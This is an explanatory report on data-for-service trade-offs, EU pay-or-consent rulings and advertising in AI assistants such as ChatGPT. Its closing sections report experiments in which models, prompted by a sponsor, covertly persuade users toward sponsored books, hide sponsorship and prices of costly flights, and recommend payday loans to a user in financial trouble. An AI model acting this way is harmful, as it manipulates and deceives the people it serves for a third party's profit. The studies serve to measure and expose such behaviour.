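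College students see each other every day and feel more pressure to join in than most people do, so the figures may be much smaller for a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a local history group. Students were also unsure that the mass deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45% on average for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so the students' doubts probably made the measured harm too small.

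Other evidence suggests that people overrate what they would lose by giving up Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks in the autumn of 2018. Afterwards, these users reported feeling better and valued Facebook less than before. Habit may therefore inflate the $48, apart from any effect of social pressure.

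These findings weaken the defenders' estimate of what users gain, but they have nothing to do with personal data, because a TikTok that kept no records and charged a subscription could trap students in the same way.

### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

People may hand over their data for almost nothing even if they care about it, so defenders of the exchange can be wrong to infer that they don't. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show why in *Too Much Data*. Data about one person often reveals something about others who resemble them, so someone who refuses to share may have little privacy left to protect.

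Their argument starts with two people and one platform. In a simple numerical example, the people are Ann and Ben, and full information about either of them is worth $10 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at $5, and Ben values his at $20, perhaps because he has an illness he doesn't want his employer to discover. The platform makes each of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If Ann's and Ben's data are unrelated, the platform buys Ann's for $5 and doesn't buy Ben's, because he wants more for it than it is worth to anyone else. This is the right outcome because the platform gets data only when it values the data more than the owner does.

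Now suppose the two are so alike that Ann's data reveals 90% of what Ben's would, and vice versa. Once Ann has sold, Ben has already lost $18 of his $20 worth of privacy. He can protect only the remaining $2, so he will sell for that. If Ben is selling, Ann has only 50 cents' worth of privacy left to protect, so the platform can pay her 50 cents instead of $5 and get complete information about both of them for $2.50.

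| Share of one person's information that the other's data reveals | Paid to Ann | Paid to Ben | Privacy the two lose | Information the platform gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | does not sell | $5 | $10 |
| 50% | $5.00 | does not sell | $15 | $15 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $25 | $20 |
| 99% | $0.05 | $0.20 | $25 | $20 |

In the second row, Ben sells nothing and receives nothing, but he still loses $10 worth of privacy. In the last two rows he sells his data, at a lower price each time, and someone looking only at the price would think he cared less about his privacy than Ann did in the first row. The losses in those two rows exceed the gains by $5, so Ann, Ben and the platform together would be better off if nobody could sell data.

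Data sales harm society as a whole when people who care little about privacy reveal facts about people who care a great deal. A low price alone does not make the outcome bad. If Ben valued his privacy at $8, the platform would gain $20 while he and Ann lost $13 worth of privacy. They would still get a poor share, but the sale would create more value than it destroyed.

The example relies on the assumption that the platform can bring about the outcome it prefers whenever more than one is possible. Ann and Ben could also both refuse the offers of $0.50 and $2, and neither would then have a reason to change their mind, because each would again have all their privacy to protect. The assumption seems reasonable for a platform with millions of users who cannot talk to each other.

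In their full model, Acemoglu and colleagues treat each person's data as a noisy measure of the facts, so a second person's data always adds some information and the price stays above zero with two people. In a simple version of that model, where the noise varies as much as the facts do, two people who are exactly alike can each charge a third of what a lone seller could. With a hundred such people, each can charge about one five-thousandth.

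They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. One remedy they propose is an intermediary that removes whatever Ann's data reveals about other people before passing the data on.

This argument is theoretical, and the researchers do not measure how much real people's data overlaps. The advertising systems described earlier are strong evidence of some overlap, because they work by learning from people who bought something and finding others who resemble them. But a person's precise location or medical history is much harder to predict from other people's data than a taste for tents, so Ben's refusal would still protect facts like these.

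### Data as payment in European law

Economists disagree about how much personal data is worth, and European lawyers have disagreed about whether it can serve as payment. The European Commission's 2015 proposal for rules on digital contracts described personal data as something consumers could give instead of money in return for a service. In 2017, the EU's data protection supervisor objected that privacy is a fundamental right, and compared a market in personal data to the market in human organs, which exists but which lawmakers need not endorse.

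The result was a compromise, Directive 2019/770, whose rules have applied since January 2022. If a consumer provides personal data to a company that supplies a digital service, and the service is faulty, they can demand a repair or end the contract, much as a paying customer can. The rules do not apply if the company uses the data only to supply the service or to obey the law. Zuboff draws a similar line between the reinvestment cycle and behavioural surplus. Although legislators gave consumers these rights, they dropped the wording that described data as something given in return, and wrote in the preamble that personal data is not a commodity.

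The directive therefore established that a company cannot escape consumer law by charging nothing. But it put no value on the data, so only customers who paid money can ask for a partial refund if the service is faulty. It also left national law to decide what happens to the contract if a person later withdraws consent to the use of their data, as EU data protection law allows.

Facebook used to tell people on its registration page that the service was free and always would be. In 2018 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined the company €5 million for stressing this without telling people clearly enough that it would use their data commercially. It fined Facebook another €5 million over how the company shared data with other websites and apps. Facebook argued that consumer law did not apply, because users paid nothing and data protection law already covered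 the matter.

A court in Rome cancelled the second fine in 2020 but upheld the first, and Italy's highest administrative court agreed in March 2021. By then Facebook had replaced the slogan with one about how quick and easy it was to sign up.

The courts accepted that data can have economic value under consumer law, and that calling a service free can mislead people who do not know how the company earns money from them. They did not say the exchange of data for a service was unfair or forbid Facebook to offer it. A company that properly explained how it makes money from its users could continue as before, and the survey by Turow and colleagues gives reason to doubt that an explanation would change much.

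### Pay or consent

It is harder to say whether a company may make people choose between paying and accepting the use of their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent counts only if people give it freely. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a German case involving Meta, that users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

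Meta relied on those six words in November 2023, when it gave users in the EU a choice. They could pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, to use Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, or use them free and consent to behavioural advertising.

The fee was well above what the company had been earning from the average user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures that put Facebook's revenue per European user at about $5 a month in early 2022, although the subscription also covered Instagram. A fee above the average may still be reasonable, since the people most willing to pay are often those advertisers most want to reach. But someone whose data was worth $5 a month had to pay twice that to keep it out of the advertising system.

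In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that in most cases a large platform will not obtain valid consent if it offers users only a choice between paying and consenting to behavioural advertising. The Board urged platforms to consider a third option that is free and has no behavioural advertising, such as a version with contextual advertising. It also warned against turning privacy into something people must pay for.

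Part of the Board's reasoning resembles the research on traps. Someone who refuses both options loses the service, so the choice is hardly free. The Board thought this loss could do real harm to people who rely on a platform for their social life or work.

The opinion does not bind companies, and the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to it in April 2025 for that reason. The phrase "in most cases" allows exceptions, and the Board did not say what fee would be appropriate. The opinion also covers only large platforms, not the many European newspapers that ask readers to subscribe or accept tracking.

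The European Commission made a binding decision under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for a handful of very large technology companies. These companies may not combine a person's data from different services without consent, and they must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version. On 23 April 2025 the Commission decided that Meta's two-way choice had broken this rule and fined the company €200 million, about half a day's worth of its 2024 revenue. Meta challenged the decision in court.

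The fine covered only March to November 2024, because Meta then changed the offer. Meta cut the subscription to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on a phone, and added a free version with "less personalized ads". The ads in this version are based mainly on what a person is looking at in the current session, along with their age, gender and location, and some can't be scrolled past for a few seconds. The Commission's decision did not settle whether the new offer was lawful.

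On 8 December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give EU users a new choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised advertising, or share less and see advertising with more limited personalisation. The Commission did not declare that this was enough, and said it would gather evidence on how many people chose each option and with what effect.

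The decision established that a company of Meta's size may not limit EU users to a choice between paying and full tracking. It did not settle how much data the free alternative may use, or how unpleasant the company may make it. Choice screens also don't help with the problem of Ann and Ben, because each person decides only about their own data. If Ann consents, Ben's refusal protects only what her data has not already revealed about him.

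Britain, which is no longer in the EU, has taken a different view. In September 2025 Meta announced a subscription there at £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 on a phone, with personalised advertising for everyone who doesn't pay. Meta had lowered the price substantially during talks with the British privacy regulator, which welcomed the result. British users got roughly the same two-way choice that the EU had fined Meta €200 million for offering, at about a third of the original price.

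## How do AI assistants use conversations to sell advertising?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It chooses them mainly based on the user's current conversation, and in many countries it can also use their earlier chats. Advertisers cannot read the conversations, but they can send OpenAI information about their own customers. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, while Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude.

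### From a test to a worldwide business

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, which set out five principles. Ads would serve the company's mission by making AI more accessible, and they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalised ads and would always have some way to avoid ads altogether. OpenAI would not optimise ChatGPT for time spent using it.

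That day it also launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription already sold in 171 countries, in the United States for $8 a month. Go subscribers get more messages and features than free users, but they also see ads. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools have no ads. Go subscribers are therefore both customers and part of the audience that advertisers pay to reach.

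OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). At first only large companies could take part. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) put the minimum commitment at $200,000 per brand. By late March more than 600 advertisers had joined, but the ads had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, according to The Next Web (2026). On 5 May OpenAI opened a self-service website for smaller advertisers and let them pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

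By August the ads had spread to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives a total of more than 40 countries at the end of that month, when the company was about to open the self-service website to businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives a total of 89 countries for August, but that probably includes countries OpenAI added in the autumn.

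Most answers still come without an ad. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the search marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found that ChatGPT showed ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, showed ads about as often.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

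A travel company that wants to reach families planning a beach holiday would bid on Google search terms such as "family hotel Algarve". ChatGPT's ad system has no keywords, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). The company would instead write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations it wants, such as "parents comparing beach holidays in southern Europe". It would also set the most it will pay for a click. In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5.

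Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT where to go in June, and says they have two small children, a $3,000 budget and a strong dislike of long flights. OpenAI first checks whether it may show an ad. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics, and out of Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory. It also excludes accounts that it thinks belong to children. This requires it to study how people use the service, because it estimates age partly from when someone logs on and the general subjects they discuss.

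If the conversation qualifies, a language model built for the advertising system uses several messages together to infer what the parent wants, and the system runs an auction. Osmundson (2026) describes this arrangement in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The auction is second-price, like the social network's in the earlier example, with each bid weighted by how relevant the ad seems. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. ChatGPT has no access to the ad unless the parent asks about it.

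What else OpenAI may use depends on the person's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the main help page for users, gave these rules:

| Information OpenAI may use | Personalised ads on | Personalised ads off |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memories | Yes, unless the person turns these off separately | No |
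| Ads the person has clicked or hidden, and topics linked to them | Yes | No |

Suppose the parent mentioned in March that their daughter was learning to swim. If personalised ads are on, that remark might help a hotel with a children's pool win the ad space in May. Otherwise, only the conversation about the holiday affects which ad appears.

The off setting is contextual advertising and the on setting is behavioural advertising, but the distinction matters less in a conversation than on a website. Someone who opens a page about tents reveals an interest in tents. The parent has revealed the family's size, budget and travel habits, all in the current chat. People can also return to the same chat for weeks. An ad chosen only from context can therefore use more personal information than many ads chosen from browsing records.

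Memories can also reach the advertising system through what ChatGPT says. When personalised ads are on, OpenAI counts ChatGPT's personalised replies as part of the current chat. If ChatGPT recalls the swimming lessons and mentions them in its answer, the advertising system can use them.

### Europe and the free version without ads

OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland. People there can still see ads based on the current chat.

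Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a notice telling users that they will get personalised ads only if they opt in. Until then, OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. The article names no region, but the terms closely resemble the European ones. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells users they can turn personalisation off, which suggests that it is on by default. The default probably matters a great deal, since many iPhone users refused tracking when Apple asked them.

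Free users can avoid ads entirely if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, don't have this option. To avoid ads, they must either upgrade to a more expensive plan or cancel their subscription and use the limited free version.

OpenAI's terms are still more generous than the pay-or-consent offer Meta made Europeans in 2023. A ChatGPT user who accepts ads but doesn't want them based on old chats can turn off personalisation and keep every feature. This option is close to the free version with contextual advertising that European regulators had urged large platforms to consider. But anyone who objects to ads based on the current chat has to pay for Plus or accept lower usage limits.

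### What advertisers receive and what they send

Advertisers get reports showing total views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted), along with average prices. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. They do see any messages a person sends them through an ad.

Clicking an ad can still reveal something about the user's conversation to the advertiser. When the parent clicks the travel company's ad, the company receives their IP address, as it would from any link to its website, and can usually tell which ad they clicked. If a bank writes one ad for people discussing debt and another for people buying a first home, it can make a fair guess at what each visitor had been talking about. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because the system matches ads loosely. OpenAI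 also said in February that it would build safeguards against very narrow targeting.

OpenAI also receives information from advertisers. In August it described two tools, Pixel and Conversions API, as important to measuring and improving campaigns. The pixel sends data about what people do on a shop's website, as Facebook's does. A conversions API sends similar data from the shop's own computers, so blocking the pixel in a browser does not stop it. Advertisers can also use "custom audiences", the industry's term for groups built from data such as a shop's customer list. A shop typically uploads scrambled email addresses or phone numbers, and the advertising company looks for accounts that match. The shop can then advertise to those people, or avoid paying to reach customers it already has.

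Shops send this data because it can make their advertising more effective, as the Facebook experiment described earlier showed. An advertiser can ask OpenAI to look for people likely to buy while still paying by the click, but the system needs data on past buyers to predict future ones. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases.

None of this breaks OpenAI's promise not to sell data to advertisers. OpenAI also tells users that it chooses ads with information "that stays within ChatGPT". This describes where the information goes, but some of it can come from outside ChatGPT, such as a shop's report that a user bought shoes on its website. The help page says that advertisers' "targeting selections" can affect which ad users see, but its list of user signals doesn't include purchases that shops report.

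Outside data would be especially useful in conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. A student's request for help with algebra, for example, reveals little about what the student might buy. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that in such cases a chatbot can rely, as social networks do, on advertisers' records of the person's behaviour elsewhere. On this view, chatbots can combine the advantages of search advertising with those of Facebook's. It is unclear how far OpenAI already does this.

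### How much the advertising earns

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ChatGPT's ads had reached an annualised run rate of $3 billion, meaning they would bring in that much in a year if revenue continued at its recent pace. The run rate was $100 million in late March, $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion before the holiday season. Friar's figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so EconoTimes is right to question whether the pace will last.

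This is fast growth, but OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if the business reached each of those run rates as early as possible, earning at the $1 billion rate from April to August, the $2 billion rate from September to November, and the $3 billion rate in December, it would earn about $1.2 billion in 2026, less than half the target. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue that year, so ads would supply at most 3% or 4%.

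The revenue per user is also small. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year comes to at most 25 cents a month per user. Many users cannot see ads because they pay for a more expensive plan, are under 18 or live somewhere OpenAI has not launched ads. If only a third of users can see them, the figure is 75 cents, still far below the $3.18 a month that Facebook earned from its average user in early 2022.

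Advertisers may not keep paying today's prices. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads, compared with $2.45 from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google, but the one account whose price Rijo knew had paid $1.72, nearly twice the $0.89 that a visit earned.

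Rijo's figures come from one account, so they are weak evidence of what other advertisers pay, and a new customer may be worth more than their first purchase. OpenAI reports better results, but it chose the examples itself. An online shop made back three times what it spent, and a technology partner found that more than 80% of visits from ChatGPT ads came from new customers. If Rijo's figures are typical, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or get better at finding people who will buy, which gives it a reason to use more data.

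### Who sees the ads

In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa tested which users see ads. They ran a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create fake accounts that differ in known ways and record how a system treats each one. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the audit in detail.

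The researchers built 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on the characteristics of real neighbourhoods. They used 335 prompts to generate more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking, which tested only commercial queries, found a much higher rate.

Accounts linked to poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% with each additional $1,000 of median household income. This effect compounds, so the odds are nearly two-thirds lower in a neighbourhood with a median income of $100,000 than in one with $50,000. If an account in the poorer neighbourhood saw ads in 3% of its conversations, an account in the richer one would see them in about 1.1%.

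The audit cannot show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, because the advertising system has access to a person's general location. The simulated accounts may also have had different kinds of conversation, some of which attracted more ads. The researchers do not claim that OpenAI set out to advertise to poorer people, and their results do not support that conclusion.

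The audit found no statistically significant difference by race, but its sample was too small to rule one out. It used fake accounts, which lack the years of chats and purchases that a real person might have, so it reveals little about how personalised ads will affect people once the system has that much data about them. The audit also took place at an early stage of a business that has changed quickly since.

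The gap between rich and poor may be wider in real life, because richer people can more easily buy a plan without ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, looked again at who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans in October.

Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. Most of the ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and they were clearly distinct from ChatGPT's answers.

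### What other companies do

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people say or type to Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December. If someone talks to the assistant about hiking, for example, Meta might later show them an ad for boots. The only way to opt out was not to use the assistant. Meta initially excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea, and said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads.

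A chat window without ads is therefore poor evidence that a company isn't using the chat for advertising. A ChatGPT user who sees a hotel ad under a question about holidays can easily guess why it is there, but a Facebook user who sees an ad for boots three days after a chat may not connect it to the assistant.

Google and Microsoft built on their existing search advertising, and advertisers reach both Google's AI Overviews (the written answers above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot through the campaigns they already run with the two companies. Google put ads in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Microsoft had ads in Copilot well before OpenAI began its test.

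Google has been more cautious with its separate assistant, the Gemini app. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads there (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By spring the app still had no ads, but Google would not rule them out (Search Engine Land, 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, has given up advertising completely.

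**Advertising in AI assistants, December 2026** (older announcements carry their dates)

| Service | Ads | What the company uses to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the Free and Go plans | The current chat, plus past chats and memories where personalised ads are on |
| Meta AI | Chats help choose ads on Facebook and Instagram | What people say or type to the assistant (policy of December 2025) |
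| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | The conversation, matched to advertisers' existing Microsoft campaigns |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | The search, matched to advertisers' existing Google campaigns |
| Gemini app | None at the last report, in spring 2026 | Not applicable |
| Claude | None, under a pledge of February 2026 | Not applicable |

### Does advertising widen access?

OpenAI defends its ads mainly by saying that they let more people use good AI. Friar told the World Economic Forum in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). The company also says that ads help small businesses find customers, and that its subscription income gives it a reason to keep users' trust.

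People who choose the free version of ChatGPT without ads get fewer messages and lose some tools. The ads therefore pay for extra messages and tools, which matter to people who cannot afford $8 a month. But ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it had any ads, so the free version did not depend on them. Investors and paying customers covered the cost, though investors will not do so forever.

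In February 2026, Anthropic argued against putting advertising in AI assistants. It ran Super Bowl advertisements in which assistants betray people who confide in them, with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In a post called *Claude is a space to think*, it argued that people tell assistants about problems they would not type into a search engine, and that a company paid by advertisers has a reason to treat those problems as chances to sell something. In its example, a person says they sleep badly. Any assistant could explore causes such as stress or bad habits, but one funded by advertisers would also have to consider whether it could sell the person something. Anthropic thought that even ads clearly separated from the assistant's answers would encourage a company to keep people talking longer, though the most helpful conversation may be short.

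Anthropic gives up less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. That overlooks Claude's free version, but he was partly right, because a promise not to advertise doesn't help people who reach the free limit and cannot pay. Anthropic also hasn't made its pledge permanent, and said it would explain why if it ever needed to change course.

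Zoë Hitzig, an economist and a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began and explained her reasons in *The New York Times*. She objected to building advertising on what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had nothing to sell. She argued that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent the manipulation this might allow. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

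She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give the company a growing reason to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it had promised people control over their data and a vote on policy changes but did not keep either promise for long.

Ten months later, her prediction looks partly right. OpenAI's main promises still stand on paper: to keep ads out of the answers, keep conversations from advertisers and offer a way to avoid ads. But the limits around them have loosened. In January, OpenAI planned to show ads only to logged-in adults and only at the bottom of answers, away from "sensitive or regulated topics". It now allows ads for people who have not logged in and is testing them while ChatGPT generates an image. Some health and finance companies may advertise, although not beside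 conversations about a person's own health. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the rules on such advertisers changed four times between March and August. In February, OpenAI told users that the most relevant ad would come first, but its help page now says that bids count too. Each change is small, and some would be expected from a company testing a new product, but all of them gave advertisers more room.

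In *Advertising Will Change AI*, written for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, dfewer shares Hitzig's worry and argues that the advertiser is a second customer and "the one with the real money". That is not yet true of OpenAI, which gets at most 4% of its revenue from ads, but it would be much closer to the truth if the company reached its target of $100 billion a year in ad revenue.

Hitzig also rejected the choice between advertising and an AI that only the rich can afford. She suggested that businesses that profit from AI pay extra so that others can use it free, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that supports service in poor and rural areas. This would have been affordable in 2026, when OpenAI could have replaced $1.2 billion of advertising revenue by raising its other revenue by less than 4%, assuming that the higher prices drove nobody away. Her other suggestions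 were an independent board with real power over how a company uses conversations, or a trust that would control the data on users' behalf.

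## Does advertising change what an AI assistant says?

Zuboff's theory predicts that companies that sell predictions of people's behaviour will eventually try to steer it. A company could do this by changing its AI assistant's answers. In experiments, most models favour a sponsor when their instructions suggest it, and many people follow the advice without noticing the promotion. The experiments do not show that OpenAI or any other company gives its assistant such instructions, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if one did.

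### Three designs

A company can show a labelled ad beside the answer, visibly separate from it. It can put a sponsored item inside the answer, such as a particular hotel in a suggested itinerary. Or it can instruct or train the model to favour a sponsor, which may bias the whole answer without adding anything that looks like an ad.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed AI companies' own documents in May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot put labelled ads below the answer. Google's labelled ads could appear above, below or, in some markets, within an AI Overview. Perplexity let people buy products in the chat but said that advertisers could not pay to appear there. Meta's documents mentioned no paid placement in Meta AI's answers. Anthropic pledged to keep ads out of Claude, including paid placements in its answers.

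| Design | Who uses it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's AI Overviews | The ad, its label and its position |
| Sponsored item inside the answer | Google in part, and some outside tools that AI agents consult | The item, and the payment only if somebody labels it |
| Model instructed or trained to favour a sponsor | No documented case among the major assistants | Only the answers |

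*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal for selling influence over a model's wording. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, and advertisers would bid to shift those probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend Hotel A or Hotel B. Hotel A wants a probability of 100%, and its bid gives that preference a weight of 20%. The model then recommends Hotel A with a probability of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60%. Ten more people in every hundred are recommended Hotel A, and to them it looks like an ordinary recommendation. Qiu and Mei knew of no working product that openly sold advertising this way.

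The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places OpenAI's ads at the "obvious" end of the range. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a report from early 2026, mentions that OpenAI planned to test more conversational ads but gives no date.

### What people notice and trust

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. It ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The chatbot guessed each user's interests and personality from the chat, picked a relevant product, and prompted the model to mention it subtly. The 179 participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

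Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant felt the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot to stop the ads.

People rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled ads than when it had none. They trusted it less when the ads were labelled, and many called it manipulative once they knew about the advertising. Only about 30 people used each version, so the differences in ratings are rough estimates. The chatbot also advertised whenever it had a remotely relevant product, and people might find less frequent ads less annoying but even harder to spot.

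### What people choose

Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads changed what anyone bought. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a real catalogue, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, while others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

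| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

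Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. Most low scores came from people who noticed nothing. When the assistant tried to persuade people without a warning, only 22.3% sensed any steering, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference, so the jump to 61.2% choosing sponsored books came from the instruction to persuade. Warnings and labels helped people spot the promotion, but the small drop in sponsored choices could be due to chance. When the assistant hid its purpose, fewer people chose sponsored books, though still far more than with the search page.

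The models almost always praised the sponsored books. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the models added caveats about the alternatives or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. This does not prove that those tactics caused the choice, because the models picked their tactics to suit each conversation.

The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the assistant genuinely convinced people. The evidence is weak, because most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were probably about as good as the others, since the researchers chose them at random, so steering people towards them did little harm.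 Real companies have more reason to promote whatever earns them most.

The effect is far larger than in the study of personality-matched ads mentioned earlier, which produced one extra purchase for about every 7,700 people reached. Here, telling the assistant to persuade changed the choice of about one person in three. The comparison favours the assistant, because these people had already come to pick a book and did not have to pay for it. But the assistant had no record of anyone's past behaviour, only what people told it in the chat. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company may need much less behavioural surplus to steer people than Zuboff's theory implies.

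### What models do for a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade, whereas *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a milder instruction. A simulated customer asks a travel assistant to recommend a flight, and the assistant's instructions suggest that it prioritize airlines that pay the travel company a commission. The assistant can recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that costs about half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's tendency to favor a particular airline could not explain the results.

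Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose job or circumstances suggested they were well off, and to 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a further test, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had and varied the commission from 1% to 20%. Most models' answers changed with the customer's finances, but the size of the commission had no consistent effect. The models do not seem to have weighed the company's profit against the customer's loss, and a suggestion in the instructions was enough to change their answers.

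When customers asked to book a particular airline, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored rival, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But on average, models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its sponsorship 65% of the time and its price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the requested one, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A travel company could label the flight as sponsored itself.

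Following instructions reasonably explains the models' behavior in the flight test, but not their advice to a customer in serious financial trouble. The instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested such a loan more than 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Clear instructions did not always work either. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it often recommended the sponsored flight even more.

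Wu and colleagues invented the travel company and wrote its instructions. Their study therefore does not show that ChatGPT sells flights this way, though the headline of View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* could give that impression. They did not train any model to favour a sponsor, which might have had a stronger effect. All the main models they tested now have successors.

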